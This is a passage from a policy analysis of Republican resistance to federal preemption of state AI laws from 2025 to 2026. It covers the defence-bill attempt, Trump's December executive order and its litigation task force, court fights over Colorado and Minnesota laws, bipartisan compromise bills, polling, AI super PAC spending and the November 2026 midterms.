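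Hendrix and Lennett mention no Republican opposition to the SANDBOX Act. Few bills attract much on their first day, but the contrast with the moratorium may also reflect the bill's scope. It would have loosened federal rules without changing state ones, so a governor who wanted only to keep his state's powers had no reason to object.

### The defence bill

The next attempt at preemption came in November. On 18 November Trump wrote on social media that "overregulation by the States" threatened the AI investment that was driving the economy. He and his officials urged Congress to override state AI laws, if necessary through the defence bill, as the Daily Herald's *The surprising issue driving a wedge between Trump and his MAGA base* reported.

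The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) was an attractive vehicle for preemption because Congress passes one every year and few members want to vote against it. The Byrd rule also did not apply to it, so nobody needed to tie preemption to broadband money. But the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so even with all 53 Republicans in favor, it would have needed at least seven votes from the Democratic caucus.

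Supporters now had a figure for the cost of state laws, which they had lacked in June. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue that Wagener expected from companies adopting AI faster. More than nine-tenths of the benefit therefore depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Supporters often cited the number of pending bills, which is much higher than the number of laws a company must obey.

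In early December, Republican leaders gave up on adding preemption to the defence bill, and Congress passed the bill without it. This defeat is harder to interpret than the one in July, when four Republicans were enough to remove the moratorium and the count on the last evening showed roughly who they were. In December, Democrats could have blocked preemption without any Republican help. Republican objections probably made the leaders less willing to risk a fight over the defence bill, but there was no roll call on preemption to show how many Republicans would have opposed it.

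### Objecting to the president's own proposal

Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who had not signed the governors' June letter, was among those who disagreed with Trump in public. He criticised the plan at a news conference on 21 November. According to the Daily Herald, he compared blocking state AI laws to mandating masks during the coronavirus pandemic and said that companies with "hugely concentrated power over our society" could also undermine people's freedom. He promised a "robust package" of AI policies for Florida. He also worried that AI would displace workers and that the boom might end in a financial slump if the technology disappointed.

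Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Spencer Cox of Utah also spoke out. Both had signed the June letter, but by November Trump himself was demanding preemption. Cox wrote on X that the country had already let social media companies damage children's mental health and should not repeat the mistake. The Daily Herald names no other signatory of the June letter as an objector. The other 15 governors may have held the same view, but given their silence, the letter does not show how many governors would oppose Trump directly.

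Marjorie Taylor Greene, described as retiring by then in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), wrote that states must keep the right to make laws "on AI and anything else". Her wording suggests that she was defending states' power to make laws in general, with AI as one example.

Some critics blamed the people around Trump rather than Trump himself. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told the newspaper that a "small cabal of tech bros" was pressuring the president and that "MAGA is not for this". Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because his main adviser on it, David Sacks, represented Big Tech. This let them oppose the policy while presenting themselves as better friends of the president than his own staff. That position was harder to sustain once Trump had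 posted his support and signed an order.

The politicians gave much the same reasons as in the summer: children, jobs, corporate power and the rights of the states. None of those quoted in the two articles mentioned loss of control over AI. Angela Paxton, the Texas state senator who had objected to the moratorium, said preemption would create "a wild, wild West", meaning that states could no longer deal with harms already happening.

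### What the White House cut from the draft

A draft of the executive order leaked on 19 November, the day after Trump's post. The news site Transformer published it first, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Draft Executive Order Would Tie Non-Deployment Funding to State AI Regulation* (2025). For about three weeks it was unclear whether Trump would sign it. The version he signed on 11 December gave agencies almost the same instructions as the draft.

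The introduction changed more between the draft and the final order. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) compares the two texts. The draft criticised California's SB 53, a law that requires frontier developers to publish safety protocols, and dismissed the idea that AI might pose a catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion". It also blamed such laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", a charge similar to the one Sacks made against Anthropic in October. The final order omits all of this and adds a mention of protecting children.

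Bullock saw the edit as a small win for people worried about dangerous AI systems. He thought it lowered the chance that federal agencies would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". He also pointed out that the AI Action Plan had taken such risks seriously in July, so the original wording would have been a change in position. Someone in the White House evidently did not want the president to mock the idea of catastrophic risk in a formal order, although Trump did so on social media the following September.

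### The order of 11 December

Trump argued that fifty sets of rules make compliance difficult, particularly for start-ups, that some states require companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. The only law he named was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force AI models to produce false results.

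The White House text then assigns work to several agencies:

| Official or agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | 30 days |
| Commerce Department | Publish a review identifying "onerous" state laws | 90 days |
| Commerce Department | Make states with such laws ineligible for part of their BEAD broadband money | 90 days |
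| All agencies | Consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants | None |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state ones | Begin within 90 days of Commerce naming the laws |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that alter AI models' "truthful outputs" | 90 days |
| David Sacks and Michael Kratsios | Recommend a federal law that would override conflicting state laws | None |

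The broadband condition resembles Cruz's from June but applies to "non-deployment" funds, the BEAD money that states had planned to spend on something other than building networks. Bullock cites an estimate that these funds total more than $21 billion, about half the programme. The Commerce Department had withdrawn its approval for such spending in June 2025, so many states were already waiting to hear whether they could use the money.

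The condition on other grants could reach further. An agency could require a state not to pass an offending law or, if it already had one, to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted. A state that accepted a three-year federal grant on these terms would in effect agree to a small moratorium, leaving its AI law on the books but unenforced for three years without a court ruling against it or a legislative vote to suspend it.

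The order exempts several subjects, but only from the recommendation for Congress. In it, Sacks and Kratsios were not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. They could exempt other subjects later. The exemptions do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or an agency from withholding a grant because of one.

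Some conservative commentators replied that officials would leave child safety laws alone anyway. Bullock thought it was more complicated, because nobody had defined what counted as a child safety law and states could rewrite many unpopular AI laws as measures to protect children.

### What a president can do to a state law

An executive order directs the executive branch. It cannot repeal a state law or exempt a company from one, and Trump's order does not purport to. The law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) said that state AI laws remained enforceable until a court or Congress acted.

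The administration therefore had to work indirectly. It could ask judges to strike down a state law, but conflict with the president's policy is not a legal ground for doing so. The order suggests two legal grounds. The first is the Constitution's commerce clause, which gives Congress power over trade between the states. Under the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine courts have inferred from it, states may not burden that trade too heavily even where Congress has passed no law.

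Bullock thought this argument unlikely to succeed against the best-known AI laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives unless it deliberately favours local businesses over outsiders, and those AI laws treat local and out-of-state companies alike. Supporters of the order prefer *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the court struck down an Arizona rule on packing cantaloupes after considering whether its burden on trade was "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefit.

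The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued that laws such as New York's RAISE Act fail that test because they are unlikely to make anyone safer. Bullock answered that legislatures, not judges, decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Justice Neil Gorsuch, whom Trump appointed, wrote in *Ross* that such choices usually belong to "the people and their elected representatives". Republican governors had made much the same point to Congress. Bullock was not a neutral observer, since his institute had helped defeat the moratorium. But he conceded that a law exempting local developers would probably be unconstitutional and that the task force might find others.

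The second argument is that existing federal regulations already preempt some state laws. It has the same weakness as the moratorium, since a federal rule must exist before it can override a state one. Bullock added that companies could have brought such cases themselves and, as far as he knew, had not yet done so against the most notable laws.

He expected the threat to funding to matter more than the lawsuits. Like Cruz's broadband condition, it would put the most pressure on poorer Republican states, whose legislators also had a political reason to avoid quarreling with Trump. The order could therefore discourage AI laws in the same states whose governors had objected to the moratorium.

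### The order in practice

The Attorney General created the task force on 9 January 2026. Her memorandum, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeats the order's language and names no state. Other parts of the order moved slowly. Members of Congress had asked the Commerce Department in August 2025 how states could use their non-deployment funds. In a letter of 11 June 2026 published by the Office of Rep. McClain Delaney (2026), they complained that by mid-May they had received no answer and that states still lacked "basic guidance". A state that does not know whether it will get the money cannot easily judge what it would lose by keeping an AI law. This uncertainty made the threat vaguer, though it may also have frightened some legislators.

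The first lawsuit concerned Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the law Trump had named. On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) called the request the department's first intervention against a state AI regulation. The government objected that the law forbade discrimination by algorithms but exempted those designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Assistant attorney general Harmeet Dhillon said that states could not make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

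Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement of the law. Colorado's attorney general had agreed to the pause while legislators rewrote it, so the suspension was not a victory on the merits, as LexBlog explains. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement. It requires companies to tell people about automated systems that materially influence important decisions about them, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

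The order's influence on Colorado's decision is open to dispute. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, by the lawyers Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), attributes the change to complaints from the federal government and industry, and concludes that such opposition can influence at least some states. But Polis, a Democrat, already agreed with much of the administration's complaint. He had invited amendments when he signed the original law in 2024 and, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, had publicly supported the ten-year moratorium. Legislators had also postponed the law in August 2025, before the order.

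The Federal Trade Commission then used the same Colorado law as its example in a proposed policy statement, arguing that federal consumer law overrides such laws wherever the two conflict. The commission was still accepting comments on 31 July, more than four months after Trump's deadline and eleven weeks after Colorado had repealed the law.

Minnesota put up more resistance. Its legislature had banned "nudification" technology, which makes realistic nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the ban violated free speech. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the Justice Department had filed in support of the company. On 4 September the judge refused to block the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives his main reasons as xAI's three-month delay in suing and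 its failure to show irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported that he also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state. xAI appealed.

Neither ruling decided whether the state law was constitutional, so the choice of targets is more informative. One law covered discrimination and the other sexual images, and neither required anyone to test or control a frontier model. Minnesota's ban also deals with a harm that Republican attorneys general had cited against the moratorium, so by opposing it the Justice Department risked offending the allies whom the child safety exemption was meant to reassure. Both states had Democratic governors, so in these cases, at least, the administration avoided a court fight with the Republican governors who had criticised its policy.

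### Who held firm and who moved

Because Trump publicly supported the second attempt, the objections in November and December are better evidence of independence from him than those in June. Mitchell reports that DeSantis and Josh Hawley criticized the signed order, so at least some Republicans kept objecting after Trump had committed himself.

| Republican | During the fight over the moratorium | Afterwards |
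|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley | Opposed it throughout | Criticised the December order |
| Marjorie Taylor Greene | Opposed it after voting for the House bill | Again defended the states' right to make AI laws |
| Sarah Huckabee Sanders | Led the governors' letter | Opposed the November proposals |
| Spencer Cox | Signed the letter | Opposed the November proposals |
| Ron DeSantis | Did not sign the letter | Opposed the November proposals and the order |
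| Marsha Blackburn | Accepted five years, then withdrew | Wrote her own federal law |
| Ted Cruz | Led the effort in the Senate | Proposed waivers of federal rules, then negotiated on safety |
| Jay Obernolte | Promoted it in the House | Combined preemption with federal safety rules |

Blackburn, whose position appears to have changed the most, had already accepted preemption in principle in July. Within six months of filing the amendment against the moratorium, she was writing a national AI law, but her proposal included the protections for children and artists that she had set as her terms. By asking her to write it, Trump let her pursue those protections as an ally.

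Tim Estes, the child safety entrepreneur, told Mitchell that every part of Trump's coalition except its technology donors could support Blackburn's proposal. In the same article, Blackburn said the industry contacted her "every single day" to push back on it. The proposal would also have to win over a White House whose AI policy had been close to the industry from the start.

Cruz's position changed more. A year after proposing exemptions from federal rules, he was negotiating with Thune and Klobuchar on a bill that would add a new federal rule. According to Stan, the bill would require frontier developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Cruz said the talks concerned biological and nuclear threats. Because the draft would also have overridden state laws, he may have accepted federal rules in exchange for the preemption he had wanted all along, but he had previously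 tried to get preemption without accepting such rules.

### Preemption with federal rules attached

The White House sent Congress a legislative framework on 20 March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Kratsios hoped Congress would pass a bill that year. A week later, Axios reported renewed momentum but no agreement on how to proceed. Republicans disagreed about platforms' liability for harm to children and about how to protect artists whose work companies use to train AI. The White House wanted to leave the copyright question to the courts, which was unlikely to satisfy the musicians Blackburn wanted to protect. Republicans were also looking for an answer to local anger over data centres, which use a great deal of land and electricity, but none of these disputes concerned loss of control over AI.

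On 4 June, Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, joined by two more members from each party, released a more detailed House compromise, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would override, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI and how companies deploy it.

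The distinction would protect most of the laws that Republicans had defended in 2025. A state could still punish someone for making a sexual deepfake, because that concerns the use of a model, but it could not require a developer to publish a summary of its training data, as a California law does. Trahan's office said the bill would also "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards that replaced those laws.

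Those standards would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each would have to publish a plan explaining how it assessed and managed catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The plan would have to cover models the company used internally, including the risk of a model getting around human oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Hawley's testing bill is much less clear about whether it covers internal use, but it would give the government far more access to the models.

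Obernolte had said in February 2025 that Congress could not preempt something with nothing, and this draft did include federal rules. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a former Democratic congressman, still called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn the minimum set by existing state laws into a maximum. Steinhauser praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought its rules were too weak to justify limiting the states. Industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

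The draft from Obernolte and Trahan is a partial test of what Republicans had been defending. After the July vote, Transformer judged that a moratorium limited to laws on catastrophic harm would probably have passed, and the draft proposes something close to that. Roll Call's report on the first objections quotes two AI safety campaigners but no elected Republican. One early report cannot establish that Republican critics were content with the draft, but their absence from it is consistent with the five-year deal Blackburn accepted in 2025, which did not exempt frontier safety laws.

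On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Hawley's bill. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

Trahan had faced strong pressure over preemption, including an advertising campaign in Massachusetts by Carson's group. On 19 November she published an outline that changed the preemption clause to "floor preemption", under which stronger state laws would survive. For example, if the federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident and a state gave them three, they would still have to meet the state's deadline, which ordinary preemption would override. Companies would gain a national minimum standard but might still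 face different rules in different states.

Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, and Democrats were about to take control of the House. The technology industry had also lost in Connecticut, where the Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law after CCIA asked him to veto it. The Republicans who wanted states to keep their powers therefore had a good chance of succeeding on frontier AI, but their success would come through a concession from a Democrat on a subject few of them had raised.

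## Republican voters, campaign money and the cost of dissent

Republicans who fought preemption often said that they, not the White House, spoke for Trump's voters. The polls mostly support them on state AI laws, but Republican voters were closer to Trump on AI in general than the dissenters suggested. There is little sign that many of these voters chose candidates based on the issue.

### What Republicans told pollsters

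YouGov asked directly about preemption in two surveys for the Institute for Family Studies, whose technology director, Michael Toscano, was a critic of Trump's AI policy. The institute's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) covers the moratorium, and its *Poll* of November 2025 covers the attempt at preemption through the defence bill.

Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey on the choice between safety and speed. Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* (2026) dates the survey to 25 April–5 May 2025. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) covered the same choice a year later. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, describe general levels of concern, and the Pew Research Center (2026) asked how much American leadership in AI mattered.

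| Survey | Date and sample | Question or choice | Republican answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies | 18 June 2025; 763 people who voted in 2024 | Support or oppose "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating AI for ten years" | 44% of Trump voters opposed; under a quarter supported |
| Institute for Family Studies | November 2025; 1,000 people | Support or oppose adding a provision "to a military spending bill" that would block states from regulating AI | Trump voters: 43% opposed, 25% supported, 32% unsure |
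| Vigers and Lall | Spring 2025; national sample of adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 79% of Republicans would keep the rules |
| POLITICO | Published May 2026; 2024 voters | Make AI safe and well regulated even if China develops faster, or move quickly to beat China even with fewer safeguards | MAGA Trump voters: 42% each way; other Trump voters: 54% for safety |
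| Anderson and Bishop | 9–15 June 2025; 5,023 adults | Whether AI's growing use in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both | 50% of Republicans more concerned |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026; US adults | How important it is for the United States to lead in AI | 54% of Republicans said extremely or very important |

In both surveys on preemption, more Trump voters opposed it than supported it, but the opponents were not a majority and about a third had no view. Trump was publicly demanding preemption by the time the institute published its November results, though some respondents may have answered before his post of 18 November. Neither question mentioned the patchwork of state laws or the race with China, the two main arguments for preemption.

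Small differences between these figures mean little. For a group that splits about evenly, the usual 95 per cent margin of error in percentage points is 98 divided by the square root of the number of people polled, or 4.9 for 400 people. Roughly half of the 763 voters in the June survey would have been Trump voters, so the true figure behind the 44 per cent could easily lie between 39 and 49.

Actual margins of error are usually wider than the simple formula gives, because pollsters weight respondents to match the population. The AP-NORC Center (2026) interviewed 412 Republicans in May 2026 and reported a margin of 5.9 points, where the formula gives 4.8. The change from 44 to 43 per cent between June and November is therefore no evidence that opinion moved. The opponents' 18-point lead over supporters in November is too large to be due to sampling error.

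*New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, describes a 2025 survey of 1,022 voters. Republicans opposed a budget provision to stop states from regulating AI for ten years by 50 per cent to 31. When another question mentioned that a ban could roll back protections for children and teenagers online, 68 per cent of Republicans said Congress should not prohibit state regulation. Mentioning children added 18 points, which helps to explain why campaigners against the moratorium talked about them so much.

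Mentioning China probably has the opposite effect, making Republicans less likely to favor safety. Gallup did not name China in its choice between safety and speed, and nearly four in five Republicans chose safety. POLITICO named it in both options, and the most committed Trump voters split evenly. Opinion may also have shifted in the year between the surveys, but they sampled different groups and asked different questions, so the size of any shift can't be measured by comparing them. Vigers and Lall note that Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep.

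POLITICO's other results only partly support the positions of the White House and the defenders of state power. Only 13 per cent of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, and about three in four wanted it to impose strict rules or set broad principles. When asked who should regulate AI, 59 per cent chose the federal government and 24 per cent the states. Voters who prefer federal regulation could still oppose a moratorium on state laws if no federal rules accompanied it. But the results suggest that most Trump voters cared more about having rules than about which government wrote them.

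Republicans were moving towards Trump's view of the AI industry. The share of Republicans who felt more concerned than excited about AI fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, while among Democrats it rose from 46 to 51 per cent. In the Pew survey of June 2026, Republicans were 20 points more likely than Democrats to consider American leadership in AI very important. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Republicans' opinions of AI companies had improved since 2024, according to the Axios Harris reputation rankings, while Democrats' had collapsed. Voters often adjust their opinions to match their party leader's, and a Republican who trusts Trump may also worry less about what his government allows.

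Few of these surveys asked about catastrophe. In a national poll from April 2025, described in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 56 per cent of Americans worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity. The pollsters found that apprehension about AI's impact was fairly similar in both parties. Republican politicians expressed much less concern in public. But it takes no effort to tell a pollster that a danger is worrying, and people may do so about dangers they seldom think about.

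### Holding a view and voting on it

A voter can dislike preemption and still vote for a Republican who supports it. When Ipsos (2026) asked 415 Republicans in May 2026 to name the country's most important problem, 20 per cent said the economy, unemployment and jobs, 10 per cent said war and foreign conflicts, and 9 per cent said corruption. Somebody afraid of losing a job to AI would probably have chosen the economy, so the results can hide concern about AI. They are also consistent with voters having an opinion about AI when a pollster asks but otherwise ignoring it.

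Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to test the connection with an experiment. They surveyed almost 6,200 people, in December 2025 according to Toscano and Bailey, in *Utah Poll*. Each respondent considered one imaginary candidate for Congress, either a Democrat or a Republican, who took one of three positions:

- making AI companies liable for harm to children
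- limiting state regulation of AI
- speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres.

The respondents then said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Because the candidates were randomly assigned to respondents, differences in the answers should come from the candidates rather than the respondents.

Supporting liability for harming children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting preemption had little effect on Republican voters nationally, but in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, they turned against Republican candidates who supported it, while in the states where he did worst, they leaned towards such candidates. This matches where the dissent came from, since most of the governors who signed the June letter ran strongly Republican states. A Republican in Louisiana or Utah had an electoral reason to resist preemption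 that one in a Democratic state did not.

The experiment has weaknesses, some of which Toscano and Stone acknowledge. They advise readers to take people's reports of how they would vote "with a grain of salt". Each of the six combinations of party and position had about 1,000 respondents. Splitting these by their politics and type of state leaves fewer than 200 in an average group, with a margin of error of more than seven points. Respondents also knew almost nothing else about the candidate they judged. In a real general election in Louisiana, a Republican annoyed about preemption would have to help elect a Democrat to act on it, so the threat is more credible in a primary. Toscano and Stone's conclusion that no position favourable to AI wins votes goes too far, because their results show Republicans in Democratic states rewarding support for preemption.

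The survey also included a rare question about loss of control. Among all voters, 69 per cent favoured major fines for a company whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant, nearly as many as the 70 per cent who would fine a company whose AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Support for penalties in both cases tended to be higher in the Republican states surveyed. Politicians in those states have tended to legislate for children first, but voters there evidently did not share that priority, at least when presented with the power plant scenario.

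### The super PACs

Woolf put the technology industry's August 2025 pledges to new super PACs at $200 million. The largest network, Leading the Future, started with about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors. The network wanted light regulation and one national rulebook that would override state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who promoted them.

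A rival network, Public First, formed a few months later to support stricter safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. Both networks had separate arms for Republican and Democratic candidates. Smaller groups joined in, including Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, and the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger regulation.

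Leading the Future's first target was a Democrat, Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The primary accounted for more than a quarter of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on House and Senate races in the election cycle. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

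Republicans received smaller sums. The table combines Stan's South Carolina figure with White's (2026) race-by-race account in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Republican | Spending by AI groups | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham, South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for her, from groups linked to Leading the Future | Lost |
| Mike Rogers, Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for him, from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
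| Rhett Marques, Alabama House seat | $960,000 for him in the primary, from Public First | Lost |
| Susan Collins, Maine Senate | $810,000 for her, from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout, North Carolina House seat | $509,000 for her in the primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her, from the Guardrails Alliance | Lost |
| Gabe Evans, Colorado House seat | $600,000 against him, from Public First | Lost |
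| Pete Ricketts, Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for him in the primary, from Public First | Won |

In these races, all the spending against Republicans came from groups that wanted more regulation. A conservative AI group paid for advertisements supporting Collins even though she had cast the fourth Republican vote against the moratorium.

Super PAC money may have influenced Republican dissenters even without attacks on them, because politicians who are never targeted can still see what happens to those who are. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes this as the main source of influence for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Such groups also raise the win rates they advertise by backing safe candidates. In 2026, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

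By the autumn the AI groups were not very frightening. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The industry had begun to use its opponents' arguments as early as November 2025, when Weigel reported that Leading the Future's non-profit arm was running advertisements calling for national AI standards to protect children, jobs and intellectual property.

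### What became of the dissenters

Opposing Trump was more dangerous for a Republican than opposing the super PACs. Marquette Law School (2026) noted in a national survey that Republican incumbents he opposed had lost primaries in Indiana, Louisiana and Kentucky by late May 2026. Those defeats give some idea of the risk a dissenter on AI might have feared, although the survey does not connect them with AI.

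None of the best-known dissenters of 2025 clearly lost a career over the issue. Hawley kept his subcommittee and used it to hold hearings on AI. He will lose the chairmanship in January 2027, along with every other Republican chairman, because Democrats won the Senate. Blackburn's children's safety bill suffered after she broke her agreement with Cruz, but within months Trump asked her to draft a national AI law. She had also begun a campaign for governor in August 2025 in Tennessee, where defending musicians against AI was not much of a disadvantage.

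Greene broke with Trump and left Congress in January 2026, before her term ended. They quarreled mainly over her demand for the release of the Epstein files, and state AI laws were at most one of several other disagreements. Thom Tillis had already announced his retirement when he cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, so AI was not the reason he left either. The Democrat Roy Cooper won his seat. Collins lost hers to another Democrat, Troy Jackson, in a year when Republicans lost Senate seats in seven states.

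The setbacks were clearer for bills in Republican states. POLITICO reports that the Trump administration told Utah Republicans it categorically opposed an AI safety bill with transparency requirements for the industry. Its sponsor, the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, complained about "an unelected federal bureaucrat" discouraging states from dealing with their own problems. In Florida, DeSantis's proposed AI "bill of rights" failed. The White House could make such bills harder to pass without defeating either man at an election. This kind of pressure is hard to detect, since a legislator who never introduces a bill does not appear in any count of dissenters.

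### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats took control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that they gained at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts. They won Senate races in Texas and South Carolina, and in Kansas, where the party had last won one in 1932.

Mathis (2026), in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, cites exit polling in which 56 per cent of voters called AI data centres a "major" factor in their vote for Congress. Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after promising to restrict the centres. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat an opponent she had called "Data Center Darline". Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. These measures are better evidence of opposition than the congressional results,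 because voters could reject a data centre without choosing between parties.

The congressional results had other causes. In a July survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 81 per cent of Democrats saw their vote for Congress as a vote against Trump. Among Republicans, 44 per cent saw theirs as a vote for him, and half said he was not much of a factor. The exit poll figure covers all voters, and a voter can name several major factors, so it does not show how many Republicans stayed at home or changed sides over AI. Franzen also found no single Democratic mandate on AI among the varied group of winners.

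Opposition to data centres also differs from fear of what companies will train in them. A large centre uses a lot of land and power, and nearby residents may expect to pay for it through their electricity bills. Weigel had already described Democrats winning the November 2025 off-year elections partly by demanding that technology companies pay more for their energy. The Daily Herald listed rising utility bills among the reasons Republicans gave that month for wanting limits on AI. Someone with that complaint might be content if the company paid the full cost or built the centre in another state, but neither would reassure someone worried about superintelligence.

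The motives can overlap. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public anger about data centres and about systems that might "automate jobs and maybe kill us all". The result of a vote on a data centre cannot show how many opponents feared extinction and how many feared a higher electricity bill.

Eight days after the election, Hawley backed a nationwide moratorium on data centres. Politico, quoted by Mathis, called him the highest-ranking Republican to do so. Halting construction would restrict the computing power available for frontier AI, whatever its supporters' reasons. It could therefore slow AI companies far more than Hawley's testing bill, which would let them keep building as long as they cooperated with the Energy Department.
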